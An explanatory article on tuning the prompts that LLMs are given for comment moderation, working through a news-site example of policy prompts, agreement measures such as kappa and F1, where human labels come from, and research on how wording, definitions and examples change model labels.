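# Prompt refinement in LLM comment moderation: does it bring model judgements closer to human ones?

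## How a language model moderates comments, and what prompt refinement means

Comment moderation means deciding which reader comments a website publishes, hides or removes. Most large sites divide this work between people and software, which now includes large language models (LLMs). These are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to continue the text a user supplies. An LLM can moderate comments without special training. The site's operator writes the rules in ordinary language, adds a comment and asks for a label. All the text given to the model is called the prompt, and in *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) named this approach after the prompt.

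The model will label some comments differently from how the site's own moderators would. The usual remedy is to rewrite the prompt and try again. Prompt refinement means doing this in rounds and comparing the model's labels with human labels after each one. A site needs the model for comments that nobody has labelled yet, so the question is whether refinement brings the model's labels closer to those the moderators would give on such comments.

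### One comment, from policy to action

Imagine a news site whose moderators have read 200 comments and would remove 40 of them. Under an article about a new bus lane, one reader has written: "The mayor's plan is idiotic, and so is everyone defending it on here." The site permits harsh words about ideas and forbids insults to people, and this comment contains one of each. The moderators would remove it. To get the same answer from a model, the site might put together a prompt like this:

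| Part of the prompt | The news site's text |
|---|---|
| Task instruction | Decide whether the comment below breaks the policy. |
| Policy | Remove comments that insult people. Leave up criticism of plans, decisions and organisations. |
| Definition | An insult is a demeaning remark about a person or a group of people. |
| Examples | "This budget is a disgrace": SAFE. "You are too thick to read a budget": VIOLATION. |
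| Comment | The mayor's plan is idiotic, and so is everyone defending it on here. |
| Output instruction | End the reply with one word, VIOLATION or SAFE. |

This is a few-shot prompt because it contains a few labelled examples; without them it would be zero-shot. Real prompts follow much the same plan. The tutorial *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* recommends four sections (instruction, definitions, criteria, examples), with examples that fall close to the boundary on both sides. *ModerationPrompts*, a public collection of prompts for classifying social media posts, puts the model's role and task in a standing "system" text, and the labelling rules and the post in a second text. It has five different prompts for Bluesky's rules, and Bluesky's policy doesn't determine which one is right. Two include the full community guidelines and three omit them, some spell out sub-rules, and one adds labelled examples.

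*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same structure in symbols. The prompt q combines an instruction, a policy and the content, and the model produces P(y = 1 | q), the probability that the label y is "violation" given that prompt. The content can include more than the text of a post. The paper's sample prompt also has slots for the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. Because the probability depends on the whole prompt, rewording the policy can change it even when the comment stays the same. A model's prompt sensitivity is how much its labels change when the prompt changes. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions on unchanged content.

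For the bus-lane comment, the model might reply that the first half criticises a plan and the second half calls other readers idiotic, then end with VIOLATION. Some models are built specifically for this task, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that this model takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion and its reasoning.

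An ordinary program has to turn the model's text reply into a decision. The documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, from the software maker Mozilla.ai, describes one such program. It adds a short output instruction to the policy, then searches the reply for SAFE, which lets the text through, or VIOLATION, which blocks it. If the program finds neither word, it blocks the text and records a parsing failure. This default is cautious, but when labels are compared, a garbled reply about a harmless comment counts as a wrongful flag, and rewording the insult rule will not fix that.

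Flagging a comment is separate from deciding what to do with it. On the discussion site Reddit, volunteer moderators can set the new LLM-based Rules Hub to send a suspect post to their review queue, filter it or remove it, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). They can also test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and read logs of why the system acted. If the system wrongly flags a post, a moderator loses a few seconds reviewing it under the first setting, but under the last the post is removed.

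### What the written policy replaces

Content moderation used machine learning well before it used prompts. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, dates the first use of trained classifiers to around 2016. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. To build one for moderation, policy staff write guidelines, human annotators use them to label large numbers of posts, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its output fits the labels. The classifier never receives the policy text. OpenAI says its own older classifiers were shown thousands of hand-picked examples of safe and unsafe text, and had to infer how to tell the two apart from the similarities and differences among the examples.

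If the news site changes its policy to allow insults to politicians, its old labels for those comments become wrong, and Palla and colleagues point out that relabelling old data is often impractical. If the policy is in a prompt, the site only has to edit a sentence. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, see the same advantage but add that the change still takes as long as writing and testing the new prompt. They also say that a prompt cannot guarantee how the model behaves, because the model developer's instructions take priority over the site's.

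Replacing labelled examples with a written prompt also has a drawback. In a set of ten thousand labelled posts, one annotator's misreading hardly matters because the other examples outweigh it, but a prompt has no such redundancy. Palla and colleagues describe prompt writing as trial and error, in which bullet points or punctuation can shift the output. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone, and that the model needed so much computing power that it was hard to run on all content. OpenAI's own systems used small, fast classifiers to select content for closer review. A written policy removes the need for labelled training data, but labelled data is still needed for testing, because the only practical way to find out whether a prompt conveys the policy is to compare the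 model's decisions with human ones.

### Where platforms use it in 2026

Reddit is the clearest public example of a platform giving plain-language rules directly to a model. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that the company tested its Rules Hub tool in more than 700 communities and opened it to all new communities in August 2026. Reddit does not consider the tool ready to replace existing systems in its larger or more complicated communities.

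On a larger scale, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that more advanced AI would take over much of its content enforcement during the next few years (Meta, 2026). Outside contractors would do less of the work, and people would keep the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. The new tools run on LLMs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By November, Meta employees had told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages, which can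 hide poor results in particular languages, and Meta did not specify in its statement whose labels counted as correct.

Smaller sites have a more practical reason to switch, because Perspective, a standalone service that scores comments for toxicity, ends on December 31, 2026. Many publishers and researchers relied on it, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the service, says demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no help with migration. In the forum thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, the makers of the Discourse forum software point users to an LLM feature that each community can adapt.

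In *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation*, Rajadesingan (2026) compared comments at the New York Times before and after the newspaper adopted AI assistance. Afterwards, the newspaper opened more articles for comments, and the quality of published comments hardly changed. These results are encouraging for editors, but they describe the comment section as a whole, not how often the software and a moderator would have given the same comment the same label.

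### The refinement loop

The news site can find that out for its own prompt with a five-step loop. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a version of this loop for GPT-4.

1. **Label.** Moderators decide on each of the 200 comments by the written policy.
2. **Run.** The model labels the same comments without access to the moderators' answers.
3. **Compare.** The site lists every comment on which the two labels differ. It may also ask the model for the reasoning behind its label, to see which phrase of the policy caused the trouble.
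4. **Revise.** Someone rewrites the prompt. If the model keeps flagging attacks on the mayor's *plan*, the policy may need a sharper line between plans and people.
5. **Repeat.** The model labels all 200 again with the new prompt, and the site checks whether agreement has risen.

Prompt refinement changes the prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged. The prompt is one part of the configuration, which is everything that determines a label apart from the comment. The configuration also includes the output format, the model version, the decoding settings (which govern how the model picks its output words) and, if the model returns a score, the cut-off above which a comment counts as a violation. If the site changes the model version partway through refinement, it can no longer tell whether the new wording helped.

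The 200 comments are the site's tuning set, the labelled comments it consults while revising the prompt. Agreement on them can rise even if the policy becomes no clearer. For example, if the site copies every comment the model got wrong into the prompt with its correct label, the model will probably get those comments right on the next run because the prompt now contains the answers. To learn whether the revision helps with new comments, the site needs a test set of other comments that moderators have labelled and that are not used until the prompt is final.

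### Measuring agreement

In its first run, the news site's model flags 50 comments, including 30 of the 40 that the moderators would remove.

| | Moderators remove | Moderators keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Model passes | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of comments on which the two labels match, here (30 + 140) / 200 = 0.85. This is only slightly better than the accuracy of a model that flags nothing, which misses every insult but matches the moderators on all 160 acceptable comments and so scores 160 / 200 = 0.80. That model's score rises as violations get rarer, reaching 0.98 on a site where moderators remove 2 comments in 100.

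Precision and recall look only at violations. Precision is the share of the model's flags that the moderators agree with, 30 / 50 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the moderators' removals that the model finds, 30 / 40 = 0.75. A model can push either one up at the other's expense, so people often combine them in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

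F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A model that flags all 200 comments has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.20. The plain average of those is 0.60, but F1 is 0.33.

Cohen's kappa starts from accuracy and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. The moderators remove 20 percent of comments and the model flags 25 percent. If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would pick out the same comment 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the time, and both would leave it up 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.65, and

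kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

Of the 0.35 that chance left open, the model has gained 0.20. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Here is the first prompt beside the idle model and a very timid one, which flags only 10 comments and is right about all of them:

| Measure | First prompt | Flags nothing | Flags 10, all correctly |
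|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.60 | undefined | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0 | 0.35 |

The first prompt and the timid model have the same accuracy, although the timid model leaves up 30 of the 40 comments that the moderators would remove. Kappa and F1 distinguish the two, but both measures count a wrongful removal and a missed insult alike, so the site also needs precision and recall to see which kind of error the model is making.

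All these numbers also depend on which comments the model is tested on. Mozilla.ai's page lists F1 scores for gpt-oss-safeguard from 0.78 to 0.92 on four public data sets. For two others, it lists false positive rates (the share of acceptable texts that the model flags) of 0.10 and 0.44. The news site's first prompt has a false positive rate of 20 / 160, or about 0.13. A site therefore cannot assume that a score from someone else's data applies to its own comments, and it should compare two prompts only on the same comments.

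How good a kappa of 0.57 is depends on how well human moderators agree with one another, which sets the human ceiling for the model. If two of the site's moderators reach a kappa of only 0.60 with each other, the first prompt is already close to that ceiling, but if they reach 0.85, there is much more room for improvement.

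## Choosing the human labels and finding how far humans agree

The news site's kappa of 0.57 measures the model's agreement with one set of human labels. If those labels are bad, a new prompt can raise kappa and still make the model a worse moderator. Before rewriting the prompt, the site has to choose whose labels to use and find out how closely people agree on them.

### Whose labels to use

The easiest labels to get are those already in the site's moderation log. But a log records what happened to a comment, and comments are removed for many reasons besides breaking a rule. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined public moderation logs from Reddit and found that almost 40 percent of the comments were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review. A harmless comment in such a thread can be labelled "removed". Bots took 44 percent of the logged actions,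 often by matching keywords. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". If the news site tunes its prompt on labels like these, it pushes the model towards repeating its old filter's mistakes.

The site can instead ask its moderators to give a sample of comments new labels. These labels measure how trained people apply the current policy to one comment at a time. *Venire* (2024), which describes a panel-review system for community moderation, has a labelling form worth copying, although survey participants filled it in. The form showed the comment, the comment it replied to and the post above them, and gave access to the guidelines for one rule. Participants judged only whether that rule, a ban on rudeness and hostility towards other users, applied. Each of the 200 test comments received ten labels.

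Fresh labels are unreliable if the form hides context that moderators normally have. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), crowd workers labelled replies with and without the comment above them. Of the replies labelled "counter-hate" (challenging someone else's hateful remark) when workers could see the earlier comment, only 26 percent got the same label when they could not, and 19 percent were labelled "hate" instead. The moderators and the model should therefore see the same context, or the site will blame the prompt for disagreements caused by missing context.

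Crowd labels come from paid strangers who have read short instructions, so they reflect what members of the public find hateful or offensive, which may differ from what the site forbids. They also depend on the design of the labelling form. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American crowd workers to five versions of a form, all with the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets. Workers who answered the questions about hate speech and offensive language on one screen called 26.8 percent of the tweets hate speech. Workers who labelled all their tweets for hate speech before going through them again for offensive language called 33.5 percent hate speech. The team took the most common of three labels for each tweet in each version and compared the versions using Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that works with any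 number of labellers. On hate speech, agreement between versions was only 0.48 to 0.60.

The policy's author can also label the comments. Only the author can say whether the ban on insulting people was meant to cover a swipe at "everyone defending" a bus lane. But because the author knows what the policy should mean, they may not notice when the text leaves it out. One person's labels also give no human ceiling, although labelling some comments twice, a few weeks apart, would show how consistent the author is. For the news site, the best choice is probably fresh labels from several moderators, with the author settling the comments they disagree on. The site wants to predict its moderators' decisions, and their disagreements will help it find unclear passages in the policy.

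### Estimating the human ceiling

To estimate the ceiling set by human agreement, at least two moderators label the same comments without seeing each other's answers or the model's. With two moderators, the site calculates kappa between their labels. With four, it can hold one out, take the majority label of the other three as the reference, and calculate the held-out moderator's kappa against it. It repeats this for each moderator and averages the results. The site then calculates the model's kappa against the same four sets of majority labels.

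The reference matters because a majority cancels many individual slips. Suppose that 20 percent of comments really break the policy and that each moderator independently gets one comment in ten wrong. A majority of three is then wrong on only 2.8 percent of comments, and the kappas come out as follows:

| Labeller | Kappa against one moderator | Kappa against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Another moderator | 0.53 | 0.66 |
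| A model that is never wrong | 0.72 | 0.92 |

If the site compared its moderators with each other in pairs but compared the model with the majority label, it would give the model an unfair advantage. The bottom row also shows that a model that makes fewer slips than a typical moderator will score above the ceiling.

The news site's model and its moderators disagree on 30 of the 200 comments. If two moderators each remove 40 comments and reach a kappa of 0.60, they disagree with each other on about 26, so the site would gain more from clarifying its policy than from refining the prompt again. If they reach 0.85, they disagree on only about 10, so the prompt or the model is probably missing something the moderators understand.

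A formal test can show whether a model's labels are close enough to human ones. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) holds out each person in turn and checks whether that person or the model agrees more closely with the remaining annotators. The model passes if it does better than at least half of the people. The same people have to label every item, which is awkward for moderators who work in shifts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels per item, measures agreement, swaps one label for the model's and measures again, then repeats this with fresh draws of items and labels. The model passes if, in at least 95 percent of the draws, the swap lowers agreement by less than a tenth of the existing human disagreement. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56.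 About 100 items are often enough.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 data sets covering text, images, audio and video. When the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set, and in 49 of those 71 the model's label raised the panel's agreement. The prompting technique made little difference. The pass rate was 37 percent for zero-shot prompts, 35 percent for few-shot prompts and 41 percent for a majority vote over several prompts. Results varied far more between data sets. All the models passed on one collection of restaurant reviews, and none passed on Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of social media comments.

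Passing the test means little if people barely agree with each other. In simulations, even a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

### Disputed decisions on Reddit

The Reddit logs show disagreement in real moderation work. Alipour and colleagues used 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits (Reddit's topic communities) that had chosen to publish their logs. The data cover five years and end at ChatGPT's release in November 2022, to avoid decisions influenced by LLMs. Many of the communities deal with politics or other contentious subjects.

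A case counted as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on the same content. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5 percent of all actions. The researchers treated the last action as the correct label. When one human reversed another, the one who made the reversal had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. This difference in experience is some reason to trust the last action, though the reversals may reflect seniority as much as better judgement.

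The 4.3 million actions concern 3.7 million comments, so most comments received a single decision that nobody reviewed. One in seven is therefore not an estimate of how often two moderators would disagree. If two moderators independently labelled every comment, they might disagree much more often, or less often because the comments that now get a second look are probably the harder ones. It is also unclear how many of the disputes were between people. By one of the paper's counts, 54 percent of the disputed actions come from cases that involved no bot, but by another, only 8 percent of disputes began and ended with a human.

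The researchers tested six models on 1,000 cases sampled from each community. Half of the cases were disputed, and each half had equal numbers of final approvals and removals. The models received each comment along with the community's name, description and rules. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed, humans only | Disputed, with a bot |
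|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

All six models did worse on disputes between people than on undisputed human decisions. Disputes involving a bot were easier than disputes between people, probably because many began when a keyword filter removed something harmless. Undisputed cases involving a bot, which the table leaves out, were about as hard as disputes between people, with scores from 0.38 to 0.51. Even on undisputed human decisions, no model scored above 0.61. These are not the strongest models of late 2026, but a better model could not solve the whole problem, because some reasons for removal were never in the prompt. When a moderator removes an entire thread, or a bot removes posts from new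 accounts, the comment's text does not show the reason.

The news site can divide its own labels the same way, calculating the model's agreement separately for comments on which its moderators were unanimous and comments on which they split. Errors on the unanimous comments are the ones a better prompt has a fair chance of fixing.

### Agreement that allows for subjectivity

Kappa counts every disagreement as an error, although two careful people can read the same hostile joke differently. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) checked whether models look better under a measure that allows for this. They compared three small models with three human labels per post in one Spanish and two English data sets of hate speech. Average kappa between pairs of people was 0.78 on the Spanish data and about 0.50 on the English. The best model, Nemo, reached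 a kappa of 0.30 to 0.34 against the human majority, and the other two stayed below 0.05.

The more lenient measure, cross-rater reliability, treats the people and the models as two groups doing the same labelling job. It divides the agreement between the groups by the typical agreement within them (the geometric mean of the two within-group values), so disagreement between the groups counts for less if members of each group also disagree with one another. The models scored 0.36 to 0.41, where 1 would mean that the groups' labels differ no more than their internal disagreement explains. Part of the improvement comes from the models' low average agreement with each other, only 0.17 to 0.24, which makes the divisor smaller and the score higher.

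Allowing for subjectivity therefore narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The prompt in this experiment didn't define hate speech and required a one-word answer, so the experiment tested models working without a policy. The models' small size doesn't fully explain the gap, because the much stronger models that Omar and colleagues tested also failed on Measuring Hate Speech, one of the English data sets.

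If human labels reflect different points of view, a model's labels might match those of some groups more often than others. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested for this in four data sets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. They ran three models with three prompts each and used regression to predict when a model's label would match an individual person's. Disagreement among the human labellers was by far the strongest predictor, followed by the choice of model. The prompt had a smaller, inconsistent effect. The labeller's gender, race and education also had small effects, with estimated probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55, and the favoured group varied between data sets.

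The strongest result is partly a matter of arithmetic, because if five people split three to two, no label can match more than three of them, however good the prompt. The weak effect of demographics also needs careful interpretation, because the analysis put people into broad pairs such as white and non-white. Omar and colleagues used 13 narrower groups in a data set on the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed the test against all the labellers together, but three of them failed against Latinx labellers. Site operators who are concerned about a particular group of readers should measure agreement with that group separately.

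### Giving people and models the same altered instructions

People's labels also change with the instructions, so prompt sensitivity is not always a defect specific to models. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave the same altered instructions to crowd workers and five models. Both groups rated how offensive some texts were and identified the emotion in others. For each version of the instructions, ten people labelled each text, and each model answered 100 times. The researchers then measured how far the distribution of answers shifted from the one under the original wording.

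| Change to the instructions | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Different label set, such as a 1–7 scale in place of five phrases | Clear shift on both tasks | Largest shifts of all |
| Added definitions | Clear shift on offensiveness, where the task and the labels were both defined | Moderate shift |
| Request for a confidence score | Clear shift on offensiveness only | Moderate shift |
| Labels in a different order | Clear shift on offensiveness (reversed), none on emotion (shuffled) | Large shift |
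| Typing errors in the labels | Clear shift on emotion only | Measurable shift |
| Labels in capital letters | No clear shift | Measurable shift, mainly on offensiveness |
| A request to be careful | Clear shift on emotion only | Small shift |

New label sets changed the answers of both people and models. Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect models more than people, but each of these changes also affected people on one of the two tasks. Capital letters came closest to affecting only models, though ten answers per text may be too few to detect a small effect on people.

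On a scale where 0 means identical answers, people's answers moved by 0.32 on average and the models' by 0.22. The human figure is probably inflated, because samples of ten answers vary more by chance than samples of a hundred. The larger difference is that the kind of change hardly affected how far people's answers moved (a standard deviation of 0.03 across kinds of change), while the models' shifts varied widely (0.14).

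Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, compared how much the layout of the task affects the share of posts that models and people flag. They ran seven models on the 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had used, changing the layout but keeping the definitions the same. Across the layouts most like the human ones, the share of tweets labelled offensive varied 1.4 times as much for models as for people, and the share labelled hate speech 1.9 times as much. These ratios are approximate because the layouts were not identical. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together, instead of separately, had opposite effects. It lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6 percentage points and raised the models' share by almost 3. The news site therefore cannot try out a new prompt on its moderators and assume that the model will react in the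 same way.

### Random comments and enriched samples

Agreement also depends on which comments the site labels. A random sample resembles the comments the model will be used on, but moderators spend most of their time labelling harmless ones. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that less than 3 percent of Twitter posts are hateful. The share was 0.16 percent in the Nigerian tweets studied in *NaijaHate* (2024), compared with 31 percent in English hate speech data sets. To save effort, researchers often raise the share of violations in their samples, for example by searching for listed words.

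Suppose the news site took its 200 comments from those that readers had reported, which is why 20 percent break the policy. The model found 75 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged 12.5 percent of the acceptable comments. If these two rates stay the same, precision depends on the base rate b, the share of comments that are violations:

precision = 0.75b / (0.75b + 0.125(1 − b))

| Base rate | Precision | Kappa |
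|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 2% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.16% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The model and prompt are the same in every row. At a base rate of 2 percent, 10,000 comments contain 200 violations. The model finds 150 of them and wrongly flags 1,225 acceptable comments. Kappa falls because almost everything is acceptable, so chance alone would produce 85 percent agreement. The human ceiling also falls as violations become rarer. Two moderators who each misjudge one comment in ten reach a kappa of 0.64 with each other when half the comments are violations, 0.53 at 20 percent and 0.12 at 2 percent, so the site should measure the ceiling and the model's kappa on the same comments.

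In practice the two rates will not stay the same, because enriched samples contain different kinds of violations. A word list, for example, finds insults that use the listed words but misses sarcasm. *HateDay* (2024) tested detection models on a random sample of one day's tweets and found that academic test sets had greatly overestimated their performance. Political hate was also more common in the sample than research data sets suggest. A news site that tunes its prompt only on reported comments could have both problems.

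The site can combine the two kinds of sample if it records how it chose each comment. Suppose it receives 10,000 comments in a month and an old filter marks 500 of them as suspicious. The moderators label 100 random comments from the marked group and 100 from the other 9,500. Each labelled comment then counts as 5 if it was marked and 95 if it wasn't. This gives an estimate for the whole month, but rare errors in the larger group can strongly affect it. If the marked sample contains 50 insults, the model finds 45 of them, and the unmarked sample contains none, the model's estimated recall is 0.90. If the unmarked sample contains a single insult and the model misses it, the estimate drops to 0.65.

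## Writing the instructions: wording, definitions and examples

The news site now has human labels to compare the model with and can start on the prompt. It will probably begin with a policy written for people.

### From a policy for people to a prompt

Suppose the site's moderators work from this house rule: "Keep it civil. Argue with ideas, don't get personal, and usually give people the benefit of the doubt." New moderators learn what this means by asking, for example, whether "personal" covers a jibe at a whole group of readers, or whether a reader can call the mayor a liar. After a few weeks they share a set of answers that nobody has written down.

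A person given a vague instruction can ask what it means, but a model has only the text and can return plausible labels without any sign that the instruction was unclear. In *What is a protest anyway?* (2026), Halterman and Keith, who study text classification in the social sciences, call this "silent failure". Whoever writes the prompt therefore has to find out how moderators interpret the instruction and include that interpretation in the prompt.

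Other parts of the document can be left out. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) made prompts from three codebooks, which are sets of instructions for people who sort texts into categories. They cut greetings, payment details and software instructions, and kept the definitions, background and worked examples almost word for word. GPT 5.4, the strongest of their four models, did about as well without these cuts.

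Advice on length is less settled. The tutorial *gpt-oss-safeguard* says the model of that name can work with a policy of about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but that early testing favoured 400 to 600, roughly a page. Applying several policies at once is hard even for models built for the job. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger version of the model scored only 46.3 percent in a test with multiple policies, so the news site would do well to begin with the insult rule alone.

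The tutorial also warns against soft qualifiers such as "generally". The house rule's "usually" is one, because it implies exceptions without identifying them. The template from LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a list of content that does not violate the policy, which is a good place for near misses, such as a furious attack on a budget.

Writing for a model can also change the policy. Palla and colleagues worry that policy experts will start to prefer rules that a model can process easily, even when a vaguer rule would suit the community better. Neumann and colleagues add that communities may reword their guidelines to stop an AI from misreading them, and that some moderators will keep the prompt secret to make moderation harder to evade. If the news site puts a new exception only in the prompt, the model will apply an exception that is missing from the rules readers follow.

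### Rewording a rule and changing it

Here are three versions of the site's rule, with the label each should produce for the comment "The mayor is a clown."

| Version | Rule | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Remove comments that insult people. | VIOLATION |
| Reworded | If a comment insults people, remove it. | VIOLATION |
| Changed | Remove comments that insult other readers. | SAFE |

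The original and reworded rules forbid the same comments, so any difference between the model's labels under them is noise. The changed rule permits insults to politicians, so a model that still flags one has not followed the edit. A single figure for prompt sensitivity combines this noise with the model's response to a changed rule, although the site wants to minimise the noise and have the model respond fully to the change.

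The site can measure the effects of rewordings and rule changes separately. For a rewording, it runs both versions on the same comments and counts the labels that differ, ideally none. For a rule change, the moderators first mark the comments it should affect. Suppose 6 of the 40 comments they would remove insult only politicians. A perfect model would switch those 6 to SAFE and keep the other 194 labels the same. The moderators must also change their labels for those 6, or the site will count six correct answers as errors.

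It can be hard to tell whether an edit only rewords a rule or also changes what it covers. "Remove comments that insult a person" looks like a rewording, but a strict reader could take it to exclude groups and so allow an insult aimed at "everyone defending it on here". One way to check is to ask a colleague to invent a comment that only one version would remove. Two prompts in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) fail this check. Both concern hate speech in the same tweets, but one is for a classifier and the other is for a model that reviews the classifier's answers. The classifier's prompt mentions a "protected group" without defining it, while the reviewer's prompt lists seven characteristics, from race to nationality. Abuse of pensioners might count as hate speech under the first prompt, but the second prompt's list doesn't include age.

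Wording can matter even when two definitions cover the same points. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 published definitions into 14 elements, such as the target, the list of protected characteristics and any exceptions. They built new definitions from these elements and tested them on three models. The Measuring Hate Speech data set's own definition had the same elements as their basic one, but on that data Llama-3 scored a macro-F1 of 0.74 with the data set's definition and 0.71 with theirs. For each of the other two models, the scores with the two definitions differed by about 0.01 at most.

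### Definitions and exceptions

If people labelled comments according to a definition, giving the model that definition should bring its labels closer to theirs. With small models, it often doesn't. Bateni (2026), in *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, a bachelor's thesis, tested three models on HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short test sentences, most of them generated from templates. Some prompts included the data set's definition, and some included labelled examples, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the sentence in question. These are some of the macro-F1 scores:

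| Prompt | Gemma-2 | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition, no examples | 0.750 | 0.831 | 0.802 |
| Definition only | 0.825 | 0.831 | 0.800 |
| Random examples only | 0.778 | 0.838 | 0.840 |
| Definition and random examples | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.829 |
| Similar examples only | 0.877 | 0.912 | 0.943 |
| Definition and similar examples | 0.841 | 0.910 | 0.933 |

The thesis also covers a more structured definition and another way of choosing examples. In all, its results allow 24 comparisons between a prompt with a definition and the same prompt without one. The definition lowered the score in 20 of them, usually by less than 0.02. The largest effect was a gain of 0.075, for Gemma-2 when the prompt had no examples.

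Definitions may also make a model less consistent. Martins dos Santos (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, found that Llama-3-8B's answers to the same HateCheck sentence varied more when the prompt included a definition. It is unclear from the thesis whether the model or the test set-up caused this.

These results are a weak reason to leave a definition out of the news site's prompt. "Hate speech" is a common term, and a model's training data will have included many explanations of it, so another one adds little. The training data won't have explained a local rule, such as one that permits insults to politicians but not to readers.

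Melis and colleagues' results help to explain why definitions have such uneven effects. On a set of deliberately difficult posts, Mistral's macro-F1 ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 depending on which elements the definition contained, while Llama-3's stayed between 0.72 and 0.74. One element was an exception for offensive remarks about someone's personality, ideas or opinions. When the definition included this exception, Mistral's error rate on harmless HateCheck sentences that resemble hate speech was 23 percent, compared with 35 percent when it had no definition, but its error rate on hateful sentences with disguised spelling rose from 21 to 29 percent. The exception made Mistral more lenient even towards sentences that the exception was not meant to cover.

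The news site's prompt has a similar exception, for criticism of plans, and a model could apply it to the whole bus-lane comment, including the insult. The prompt should therefore include the moderators' rule: "If a comment contains both criticism and an insult, remove it."

The instructions also need a rule for comments that quote insults or hate speech. Llama-3 misjudged 94 percent of the HateCheck sentences that oppose hate speech, many of which quote it. Newer and larger models may do better, but the site still has to decide how to treat comments such as "Can we stop calling each other idiots?"

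### Labelled examples

An example can show where a boundary lies when a definition is too general. Çelebi and Penczynski measured how much examples help on three tasks. In one, the model had to tell promises from empty talk in chat messages from an economic game. In the other two, it judged how many steps ahead a player was thinking, once in a voting game and once in coordination games. The table gives the percentage of messages on which GPT 5.4 matched the human label.

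| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line category descriptions | 73 | 47 | 50 |
| One-line descriptions and examples | 90 | 85 | 70 |
| Full instructions | 74 | 81 | 81 |
| Full instructions and examples | 88 | 84 | 82 |

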